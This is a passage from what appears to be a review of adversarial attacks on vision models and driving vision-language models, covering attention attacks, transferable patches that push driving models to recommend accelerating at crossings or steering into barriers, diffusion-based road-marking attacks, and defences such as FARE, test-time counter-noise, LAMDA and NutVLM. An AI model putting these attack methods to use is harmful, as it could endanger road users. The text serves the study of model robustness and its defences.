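Segmentation networks use the features of individual image patches, either alongside or instead of a single vector for the whole image. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) tested whether the choice of pretraining protects these networks from adversarial attacks. They compared seven self-supervised backbones with one trained on labels, all pretrained on ImageNet and mainly ResNet-50 in size.

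Self-supervision helped somewhat in classification. The best backbone, MoCoV3, lost 46% of its accuracy on average across the attacks on ImageNet, while the supervised backbone lost 55%. This advantage largely disappeared in segmentation. With frozen backbones and a DeepLabV3+ decoder, SwAV had the highest clean mIoU on Cityscapes, at 66.5. Under attack, every model lost between 74% and 84% of its score on both Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. That would reduce SwAV's mIoU on Cityscapes to between 11 and 17.

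Çağatan and colleagues infer from these similar losses that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation decoder. The losses would also be similar if all the backbones were about equally fragile at the patch level. An attack by Silva and colleagues supports this explanation, since it never uses the decoder.

That attack targets attention, the step in which a transformer decides how much each patch should draw on every other patch. Let A be the attention weights for the clean image and A′ those for the altered one, in head h, from patch r to patch c. Leaving out an averaging factor, the attack minimises

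$$\sum_{h}\sum_{r,c} A_{h,r,c}\,A'_{h,r,c}$$

If a patch of a cyclist gives three other patches attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the attack changes these to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the sum of the products of the original and current weights falls from 0.54 to 0.18. The patch now draws mainly on a part of the image that previously had little weight. The full attack also shifts the embedding, and it uses neither labels nor text.

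With a budget of 8/255, the attack lowered the mIoU of a small DINOv2 model with a linear segmentation head from 42.0 to 0.8 on ADE20K. An attack designed for segmentation lowered it to 1.0, and attacking only the embedding lowered it to 2.6. Depth estimation was harder to disrupt. The error on indoor scenes rose from 0.49 to 1.46, compared with 1.44 when only the embedding was attacked and 2.60 under an attack designed for depth. Attacking attention made the most difference in captioning, where it did much more damage than attacking the embedding. ADE20K isn't a driving dataset, but the segmentation result matters for driving because DINOv2 is one of the strongest backbones in bad weather.

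Çağatan and colleagues fine-tuned their backbones on new classification tasks and found that a backbone's weakness to universal perturbations on ImageNet strongly predicted its weakness afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Weakness to per-image perturbations barely carried over, with a correlation of 0.12. A carmaker that fine-tunes a backbone may therefore inherit its weakness to universal perturbations, which are the easiest to prepare in advance.

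### Driving vision-language models

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model to describe the scene and recommend an action. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack computed on one such model works on others. The models were Dolphins, with a CLIP encoder; OmniDrive, with an EVA-02 encoder; and LeapVAD, with the image-processing part of Qwen-VL.

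The tests took place in the CARLA simulator and used printed-style patches instead of changes to every pixel. A patch on a bus shelter at a pedestrian crossing was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. A patch on a motorway billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier. The attacker had no access to the models' internals and improved each patch over about 6,000 queries to one model.

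The table gives the percentage of frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action, first at the crossing and then on the motorway.

| Patch computed on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 / 78.3 | 58.3 / 61.7 | 62.1 / 65.4 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 / 64.2 | 84.4 / 85.7 | 68.5 / 70.8 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 / 68.1 | 72.1 / 74.3 | 71.7 / 73.9 |

The patches worked in 58% to 74% of frames on unseen models, compared with 72% to 86% on the source models. The transfer tables don't give the rate of unsafe advice without a patch, so some of the unsafe advice may not be due to the patches.

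Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate as success on the unseen model divided by success on the source model, and report rates of 0.73 to 0.92. Their rate for the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive does not follow this definition. The patch succeeded in 72.1% of OmniDrive's frames and 71.7% of LeapVAD's, which gives a rate of 1.01. The paper reports 0.85, which is 72.1% divided by the 84.4% success rate of OmniDrive's own patch. The motorway figure has the same error.

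The correction weakens Fernandez and colleagues' argument that OmniDrive's different encoder partly isolates it and that similar encoders explain transfer. It raises OmniDrive's mean incoming rate at the crossing from 0.81 to 0.89, making it the most exposed of the three models. The differences may be too small to rank the models, since each figure comes from five runs of 8 to 12 sampled frames. The finding that patches transfer between all three models is much better supported than the encoder explanation.

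Combining several models' predictions lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points but left it at 58% to 64%.

A later attack changes the video itself. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, work in two stages:

1. A detector finds the objects in selected frames. The attack perturbs only those regions, using a public vision-language model called TCL, so that the frames no longer match their captions. The budget is 32/255.
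2. The attack then perturbs the regions where the object masks change between neighbouring frames, with a budget of 16/255. It uses LanguageBind, a video model that extends a CLIP encoder, and makes the features of neighbouring frames less similar.

They tested the result on Dolphins and two general models, Video-LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, using 800 BDD100K videos and 85 nuScenes scenes. The table gives success rates in percent.

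| Unseen model | BDD100K, PGD | BDD100K, first stage | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, first stage | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 47.2 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 57.6 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 44.8 | 45.0 | 84.2 | 64.7 | 96.5 |
| Dolphins | 36.2 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 47.1 |

The results cover only the three unseen models, not the two source models, so they do not show how much the attack weakened in transfer.

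The measure of success is also weak. An attack counts as successful if the model's descriptions of the original and altered videos share less than half of their words. "The car slows down at the red light" and "the vehicle brakes for the traffic signal" share only "the" out of 12 different words, an overlap of 8%, so this harmless rewording would count as a success. Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that training on driving scenes made Dolphins more robust, but its answers may instead share more words because they follow a fixed pattern, whatever the video shows.

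Some of the gain from the second stage may come from the larger perturbation rather than from targeting motion. That stage lowered the frames' structural similarity to the originals from 0.93 to 0.82 on BDD100K. The perturbation budget of 32/255 is four times the usual 8/255, so the changes may be visible.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

One defence is to train CLIP's image encoder on perturbed images. TeCoA perturbs ImageNet images with the label attack from the start of this section and trains the encoder to classify them correctly. This ties the encoder to ImageNet's class names and can distort its features for everything else.

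FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP*, uses the embedding attack instead. With φ<sub>org</sub> as the original encoder, which stays fixed, it trains the new encoder φ to minimise

$$\sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\|_2^2$$

The inner search finds the altered image whose vector is furthest from the clean image's original vector, and training moves the altered image's vector back toward the original. The method needs no labels, and systems built on CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining. Two passes over ImageNet use about 0.2% as much computation as training CLIP did.

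Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small change in an image's vector changes its similarity to any sentence t only a little:

$$\bigl|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\bigr| \le \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2$$

The guarantee is weak in practice because the gaps between CLIP's similarities are small. If the similarities of two sentences differ by 0.04, as in the earlier example of a wet and a dry road, the bound guarantees that the same sentence scores highest only while the vector moves by less than 1% of its length. Fine-tuning therefore still lowers accuracy on clean images. The table gives the averages over the 13 datasets in percent.

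| Encoder and training budget | Clean | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is that it loses less clean accuracy, 6 or 12 points depending on the perturbation budget, compared with 13 or 19. Its half-point lead in robust accuracy at 4/255 comes entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which even the original CLIP scores 52%, little better than guessing.

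*Robust CLIP* does not test perception tasks such as segmentation. Its training loss controls the vector for the whole image, so the protection may not extend fully to the patch features that a segmentation decoder uses. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) later reintroduced text guidance to adversarial fine-tuning, citing limitations in the attacks that earlier methods trained on.

Replacing the encoder also blocked transferred attacks. Adversarial images computed at 4/255 on LLaVA with the original CLIP did not lower LLaVA's captioning score once it used a FARE encoder trained at 2/255. But perturbations computed on the FARE version lowered its score from 109.9 to 31.0. If a carmaker uses a robust encoder with public weights, an attacker can compute perturbations on those weights.

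Adversarially trained models may even help the attacker. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) computed perturbations with a budget of 16/255 on four small ImageNet classifiers, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, and applied them to larger models. The table gives the larger models' remaining accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Perturbations computed on | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
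|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained models | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard models | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The fair comparison is within each column, because the two groups of targets may differ in clean accuracy. The adversarially trained sources lowered the accuracy of standard targets by an extra 6 points and that of adversarially trained targets by an extra 35. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training gives different models similar features, and therefore a shared weakness.

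The models in this experiment were not versions of CLIP, so the size of the effect in CLIP is unknown. But *Robust CLIP* tested transfer only from the original encoder to robust ones, the direction in which Awad and colleagues found attacks weakest. A harder test would be to compute a perturbation on one public robust CLIP and apply it to another.

### Counter-noise at test time

Another approach leaves CLIP's weights alone and adds noise to each incoming image. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, observed that small random noise moves CLIP's vector less for an attacked image than for a clean one. They call this false stability and measure it with

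$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

Here f is the image encoder and n is the random noise. If the vector has a length of 10 and the noise moves it by 1, τ is 0.1. Their method, test-time counterattacks (TTC), works as follows:

1. It adds random noise of up to 4/255 and calculates τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, it treats the image as clean and passes it on with only the random noise.
3. If τ is lower, it takes two PGD steps that push the vector as far as possible from its current position. This is the embedding attack again, now in the hands of the defender.
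4. It combines the noise from these steps, giving later steps more weight, and CLIP classifies the result.

FPT-Noise, a later method, compares how far the vector moves under weak and strong noise, adjusts the counter-noise to each image, and adds flipped and cropped copies. *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the method with TTC and fine-tuned encoders on 16 datasets, using a small CLIP model and a budget of only 1/255. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks that needs no manual tuning. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

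| Method | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| FARE | 49.6 | 29.1 | 28.6 |
| TTC | 59.8 | 39.2 | 6.9 |
| FPT-Noise | 60.4 | 55.1 | 56.9 |

Counter-noise seems to reduce clean accuracy much less than fine-tuning does, by about 1 to 2 points on average. With TTC, however, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.7% to 49.4%. TTC also gave almost no protection against AutoAttack.

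The robust accuracy scores for FPT-Noise are probably far too high. Deng and colleagues assume the attacker knows CLIP's weights but doesn't know a defence is running, so the perturbations target plain CLIP. On STL10, a set of everyday objects, FPT-Noise scored 95.6% under AutoAttack and 95.4% on clean images. Apart from chance variation, accuracy under the strongest possible attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker could always leave the image unchanged.

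An attacker who knew about the defence could search for perturbations that also evade it. Against TTC, for example, these could be perturbations that keep τ above 0.2, so that the method adds only random noise. Xing and colleagues themselves note that such adaptive attacks have broken earlier test-time defences.

The extra computation would also be a problem in a car. Deng and colleagues measured 26 milliseconds per image for TTC and 44 for FPT-Noise. Processing one image at a time, TTC would handle about 38 images a second and FPT-Noise about 23, but six cameras at 10 frames a second produce 60.

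## Physical and natural-looking attacks on driving perception, and defences

Most of the attacks on SAM and CLIP described so far change the digital image between the camera and the network, so the attacker needs access to the car's data. An attacker does not need that access to stick a printed patch on a road sign, cast a shadow across it or shine a light on it. The camera records the altered scene, and one altered sign can affect every car that passes it.

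A change of 8 steps out of 255 in pixel values would mostly be lost to printing, distance and camera noise. A physical attack therefore makes strong changes to a small area, or patch. The patch has to work from far away, where it covers a few pixels, and from close up, at different angles and in different light. It can use only colours that a printer can reproduce.

Attackers prepare for this with expectation over transformation, a method that optimises a patch for its average effect over many simulated views:

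$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\bigl[L\bigl(f(T(x,\delta)),\,y^*\bigr)\bigr]$$

T places the patch δ in the scene x with random changes of position and lighting, f is the driving model, and y\* is the attacker's target output. The loss L measures how far the model's output is from y\*. A patch that works from only one exact viewpoint has a high average loss.

Early work focused on signs. *Rogue Signs* (2018) introduced an attack that alters harmless signs so that a network classifies them as traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) used altered speed-limit signs to fool a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, without access to the network's internals.

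### Patches at different distances

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, measured how the effect of the bus-shelter and billboard patches changes as the car approaches. They used the same CARLA scenes and driving models as the transfer experiment in the previous section. The bus-shelter patch, one metre square, covers 5% to 7% of the image width when the car is 10 metres from the crossing. Dolphins, one of the three models, shrinks the camera image to 336 × 336 pixels, so the patch is about 20 pixels wide at that distance and would be about 7 pixels wide at 30 metres. The patches worked best between 10 and 25 metres and failed beyond 30 metres.

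The models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76% of frames with a patch, compared with 4% to 6% without one. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian at the crossing in 21% of frames with the patch and 92% without it. The transfer experiment by Fernandez and colleagues lacked a no-patch baseline, but the low unsafe rate without a patch here suggests that the patches caused most of the unsafe advice there too.

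The unsafe advice reportedly lasted for six to eight consecutive frames, sampled half a second apart, which would defeat a filter that waits for several frames to agree. However, one model's reported motorway average of 7.8 frames doesn't fit this timing. At 85 km/h, a car takes 3.4 seconds to cover the 80 metres over which the billboard is visible, which is enough for only seven frames.

The simulated views also varied little, with shifts of up to 5 pixels and brightness changes of up to 10%, much less than the difference in brightness between noon and dusk. Fernandez and colleagues leave tests with real displays to future work.

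### Fine-tuned vision-language models under attack

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, came to a much more favourable conclusion about vision-language models. They fine-tuned six of them, including LLaVA, Qwen-VL and NVILA, on three driving tasks and compared them with conventional networks trained on the same data. Each task had its own attack:

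- For sign recognition on GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs, the attack searches for the shape and darkness of a shadow that makes a network misread the sign.
- For lane centring, where the model chooses between steering left, right and straight ahead in CARLA images, the attack puts a patch that looks like dirt on the road.
- For vehicle detection, also in CARLA, the attack covers a car with a camouflage pattern.

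The table gives accuracy in percent. The figures for the vision-language models are averages over the six models, calculated from the study's results for models fine-tuned on one task each.

| Task | Conventional network | Clean | Attacked | Vision-language models, clean | Vision-language models, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | YOLOv5 | 94.9 | 55.8 | 95.2 | 82.5 |
| Signs | ViT-small | 96.2 | 23.1 | 95.2 | 82.5 |
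| Lane centring | CLRerNet | 90.9 | 50.5 | 95.3 | 87.5 |
| Vehicle detection | YOLOv5 | 97.0 | 62.3 | 95.2 | 89.8 |

MohajerAnsari and colleagues summarise this as a loss of 33% to 74% for the conventional networks and under 8% on average for the vision-language models. In their detailed results, the vision-language models lose 8.7 points on average, and 12.7 on signs alone. The difference between the two averages seems to come from NVILA, for which the study gives two accuracies on shadowed signs, 86% and about 98%. With the higher figure, the average loss is just under 8 points.

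The models can be called "inherently" robust only if they withstand attacks computed against them. MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe the attacks as black-box and "unseen", meaning that no model was trained on the attacked images, but they don't report recomputing the attacks for each vision-language model. All three attacks come from earlier papers that aimed them at conventional networks. The results are what one would expect if the team reused images made to attack those networks, since perturbations often transfer poorly between models that don't share weights.

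The patch experiments in CARLA, by several of the same researchers, support this reading. Patches optimised by querying a driving vision-language model succeeded in about three-quarters of frames. The tasks and attacks differ, so the rates are not directly comparable. But the shadow attack also needs only a network's outputs, so the team could have repeated it against each vision-language model.

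The robustness also requires a lot of computing. On an A100 data-centre GPU, LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per image and NVILA, a newer model, took 80. MohajerAnsari and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as the usual limit for driving perception. Storing LLaVA's weights at lower precision, which normally saves resources, slowed it to 2.2 seconds with 8-bit weights and 11.7 seconds with 4-bit weights. The six models need between 6 and 26 GB of storage each, and three times as much if each task has its own copy. A single copy trained on all three tasks was about as accurate under attack as separate copies.

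Adversarial training was a poor alternative for the conventional networks. It raised ViT-small's accuracy on shadowed signs from 23% to 60% but lowered its accuracy on clean signs from 96% to 68%.

### LAMDA

In August 2026, part of the same team tried to get some of this robustness into networks small enough for a car. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, introduced LAMDA, which uses text only during training. Unlike the adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP in the previous section, it trains on clean images alone:

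1. NVILA describes the training images of each sign class in a sentence, such as a white sign with a red border and the number 50.
2. The frozen text encoder of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, turns the descriptions into vectors and averages them into one target vector per class. It does the same for the class names.
3. A small adapter converts the features of an ordinary image network into vectors of the same kind.
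4. The image network trains on sign labels as usual, with two extra losses that use the fixed text vectors.
5. After training, the developers discard the adapter and the text vectors. The network that remains has its original size and speed.

One of the extra losses pulls the adapter's vector t for an image towards the description vector d of the correct class y and away from those of the other classes:

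$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log\frac{e^{\,t\cdot d_y/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\,t\cdot d_c/\tau}}$$

This has the same form as CLIP's loss for matching an image to texts, with a temperature τ in place of the scale factor. The other extra loss uses the name vectors n. It gives the classifier a target between 0 and 1 for every class c, where σ is the sigmoid function:

$$q_c = \sigma\bigl(n_y\cdot n_c/\tau_p\bigr)$$

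Suppose the sign is "speed limit 50", its name has a similarity of 0.9 to "speed limit 60" and 0.5 to "no entry", and the temperature τ<sub>p</sub> is 1. The targets are then 0.73 for the correct class, 0.71 for "speed limit 60" and 0.62 for "no entry". The network learns from these targets which signs are related, and learns to tell them apart from the ordinary label loss.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested four networks on GTSRB and on LISA, a set of American signs, against simulated shadows, simulated light patterns such as sunlight or headlights, and printed patches. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack before and after adding LAMDA, calculated from the reported baselines and gains.

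| Dataset and network | Shadow | Natural light | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 61.4 → 73.9 | 75.8 → 79.4 | 50.4 → 54.8 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | 56.7 → 65.9 | 73.8 → 76.1 | 55.3 → 60.4 |
| GTSRB, Swin-T | 71.1 → 74.4 | 75.6 → 76.6 | 66.9 → 69.1 |
| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | 68.1 → 76.3 | 71.1 → 75.4 | 58.9 → 60.8 |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | 61.6 → 66.3 | 48.4 → 50.9 | 51.5 → 55.1 |
| LISA, ResNet-34 | 58.4 → 64.8 | 42.3 → 55.5 | 56.8 → 64.6 |
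| LISA, Swin-T | 60.5 → 65.1 | 40.8 → 52.1 | 53.0 → 55.1 |
| LISA, ViT-B/16 | 60.2 → 70.3 | 43.3 → 44.7 | 43.6 → 46.5 |

LAMDA helped in all 24 combinations, by 5.4 points on average. The largest gains were 12.5 points under shadows and 13.2 under natural light. With LAMDA, the networks still misclassified between a fifth and more than half of the attacked signs.

The meaning of the text seems to matter. With text vectors for irrelevant content, ResNet-18's accuracy under shadows fell by 6.4 points instead of rising by 12.5. Used alone, the two extra losses added 3.0 and 4.9 points, much less than they added together.

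The comparison with nine other defences is less reliable. Five of the changes listed for Swin-T under shadows, including −11.71 points for label smoothing and −14.53 for randomly resizing the image, match to two decimal places those the 2025 study listed for ViT-small. ViT-small is a different network, and its accuracy under shadows started 48 points lower. Such a match is very unlikely to be chance, so at least one set of numbers is probably wrong. All four networks with LAMDA also score 99.99% on clean GTSRB signs, which is surprisingly uniform and deserves an independent repeat.

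MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed all the attacked images on two fixed networks and then reused them, so these are transfer attacks. LAMDA does not hide the network's gradients, so an attacker with a copy of the trained network could compute a patch against it directly. The team leaves that test to future work.

LAMDA's physical test used two printed bars, stuck on a 35 mph speed-limit sign and covering about 19% of it. The sign was photographed from four distances, and the four networks read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases without LAMDA and in 12 of 16 with it. The greatest distance was 4.6 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second. The test therefore gives little evidence of how LAMDA performs at the distances from which a car has to read a sign.

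### MIRAGE

A patch is conspicuous, and image filters can often weaken it. MIRAGE looks for changes that could pass for ordinary shadows or wet asphalt. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, used it in May 2026 against MapTR, a network that draws lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings on a map seen from above. A car's planner uses such a map to choose its path. The search works as follows:

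1. The encoder of a diffusion model trained on driving scenes compresses the six camera images of a nuScenes scene into latent images z.
2. The program adds a small change δ to the latent images and some noise, then runs the last 6 of 20 denoising steps. A ControlNet receives the true road map, which keeps the layout in place.
3. MapTR processes the redrawn images, and a loss measures how well the attack is working.
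4. Projected gradient descent adjusts δ to improve the attack, for 30 rounds.

CLIP keeps the changes plausible. With V as its image encoder and T as its text encoder, an extra loss compares the change in the image with a prompt such as "a wet road surface":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = 1-\cos\bigl(V(x_{\text{adv}})-V(x),\;T(\text{prompt})\bigr)$$

Another term penalises changes that resemble "distorted cars, warped buildings, unnatural sky". The shadow prompt did not weaken the attack, and the wet-road prompt weakened boundary removal by only about four points.

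Wang and colleagues tried to remove real boundaries from the map and to add false ones, using 100 random scenes for each. They compared MIRAGE with PGD applied to the pixels and with AdvPatch, a roadside patch. The table shows the results for boundary removal. Two vision-language models, InternVL3 and Gemma 4, produced the realism figures by judging images from both kinds of attack.

| Attack | Boundaries found per scene | After JPEG compression | After median filter | After diffusion purification | Planned path off the road | Judged realistic |
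|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.14 | – | – | – | – | 96.5% / 98.5% |
| Pixel PGD | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 | 55% | 52% / 28% |
| AdvPatch | 6.58 | 7.61 | 7.93 | 7.89 | 39% | 8.5% / 0% |
| MIRAGE | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 | 52% | 79.9% / 84.4% |

MIRAGE removed 58% of the boundaries, compared with 72% for PGD, but its effect survived filtering much better. A median filter smooths away fine noise but not a broad shadow. Diffusion purification, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, also does little to a change that already looks like part of a normal photograph.

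MIRAGE was also the only attack that added boundaries, about 1.9 per scene. PGD had the same goal but removed 1.8 per scene. The planner stopped early or swerved in 33% of the scenes with MIRAGE's false boundaries, compared with 25% for PGD and 5% for AdvPatch. Diffusion purification worked better here, removing about three-quarters of the added boundaries.

The 96% rate of corrupted paths for boundary removal is less meaningful than it seems, because it counts every scene in which the planned path's cost increased. By the same measure, AdvPatch corrupted 87% of paths in the injection test, although it hardly changed the number of boundaries.

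The experiment also lacks a control for the redrawing, because Wang and colleagues compare the attacked scenes with the original photographs, not with scenes that the diffusion model redrew without an attack. Perception networks often do worse on regenerated driving images, so the search for δ may not account for the whole drop in performance.

The realism ratings are better evidence for a ranking than for exact percentages. Neither judge was human, and the two agreed on which images were unrealistic only slightly more often than chance. PGD's low score may also reflect its large perturbation budget of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 25/255, or about three times the usual 8/255.

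#### Natural failures and chalk marks

Even without an attacker, MapTR missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 nuScenes samples, though most of the errors were too small to affect the planner. Wang and colleagues picked 150 of the worst samples, 50 for each of three kinds of failure. The planned path left the road in 28% of the samples that combined missing and false boundaries and in 24% of those with mainly missing ones. Under MIRAGE's attack, it left the road in 52% of randomly chosen scenes, so a failure that is rare in ordinary driving became common.

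This makes MIRAGE a stress test as well as an attack. The in-simulator tests described earlier generate a condition, such as a dust storm, and count the failures, while MIRAGE uses the tested network's gradients to find a version of a scene that makes it fail. The network's developers have those gradients, though an outside attacker may not, and could add the scenes MIRAGE finds to their training data or use them to check each new version of the network. The search takes about eight minutes per scene on two A100 GPUs.

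MIRAGE changes each camera's image separately, so a shadow in the front camera's image may not continue in the image from the camera beside it. Some of its scenes may therefore be impossible to reproduce on a real road.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a closed university road. They ran MIRAGE on a recording of the road with the prompt "patterns on the ground", chalked the rough shapes onto the asphalt, and drove over the section again. As intended, MapTR no longer drew the central divider with the removal pattern, and with the injection pattern it drew a pedestrian crossing that wasn't there. But they tested only one stretch of road and did not try arbitrary chalk marks, which might also have confused MapTR.

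The attack had a weaker effect on VAD, a network it wasn't computed for, which plans a path directly from camera images. The boundary-removal images changed VAD's three-second path by an average of 0.54 metres, compared with 0.46 metres for both PGD and AdvPatch.

### NutVLM

Filters that treat every image alike did little against MIRAGE. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NutVLM*, instead put a detector in front of a driving vision-language model and chose the response according to the kind of attack. A network reconstructs the image block by block, and the reconstruction errors show where the image looks abnormal. A patch concentrates the errors in one region, while pixel noise spreads them out. The detector measures this with

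$$C = C_{\text{local}}\,(1-H)^{0.8}$$

Here C<sub>local</sub> is the share of the total error in the largest connected region, and H is the entropy of the errors, which is close to 1 when they are spread evenly. If a patch has a C<sub>local</sub> of 0.7 and an H of 0.3, C is 0.53. For noise with a C<sub>local</sub> of 0.1 and an H of 0.95, C is 0.009. Once the detector has flagged an image as attacked, a C above 0.02 indicates a patch and a lower value indicates noise.

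NutVLM covers a detected patch with a grey mask. For noise, it changes the prompt instead of the image. It uses CLIP to compare the image with the driving instruction, and if their similarity is below 0.2, it runs a short optimisation to find a text vector that fits the image better. It then converts this vector into the nearest words in the driving model's vocabulary and appends them to the instruction. The added text is often not real language and includes fragments such as "remncar".

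Peng and colleagues tested NutVLM with Dolphins on driving videos at four attack strengths, where level 0 means clean images. The scores for noise attacks combine accuracy, similarity to reference answers and a rating by a GPT model, while those for patches on signs use only the GPT rating.

| Attack level | Noise, undefended | Noise, NutVLM | Patches, undefended | Patches, NutVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
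| 0 (clean) | 45.0 | 46.8 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| 1 | 45.5 | 45.7 | 52.5 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 43.6 | 45.0 | 52.4 | 56.9 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 44.6 | 51.1 | 56.1 |
| 4 | 40.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 53.6 |

On the noise benchmark, NutVLM raised the average score by 1.8 points on clean images and by 0.9 on attacked ones. The detector must have wrongly flagged some clean images as attacked, since their score would otherwise not have changed. The added words may improve the model's answers whether or not an image has been attacked. Masking patches looks more like a real defence, since it added 4.7 points on average under attack and 0.5 on clean images.

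The paper's headline improvement of 4.89% is the sum of the average gains on the two benchmarks, 1.06 for noise and 3.83 for patches.

NutVLM also lowered scores on some individual tasks, which the averages don't show. At the strongest noise level, the score for questions about traffic lights fell from 59.0 to 54.8 with NutVLM, and the score for detailed scene descriptions fell from 36.4 to 29.0. On the driving videos, the detector correctly classified images as clean, patch or noise only 72% of the time.

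In a wider test, three of six further attacks on Dolphins were too weak to test a defence, because the model scored above the 45.0 it reached on clean images. Peng and colleagues also did not attack the detector itself. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for a patch that keeps the reconstruction error low.

The prompt-correction defence slowed Dolphins only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44 frames per second on a high-end consumer graphics card. Even without it, the model took more than two seconds per frame. A car at 50 km/h travels about 30 metres in that time, which is the distance at which the bus-shelter patch first comes into view.
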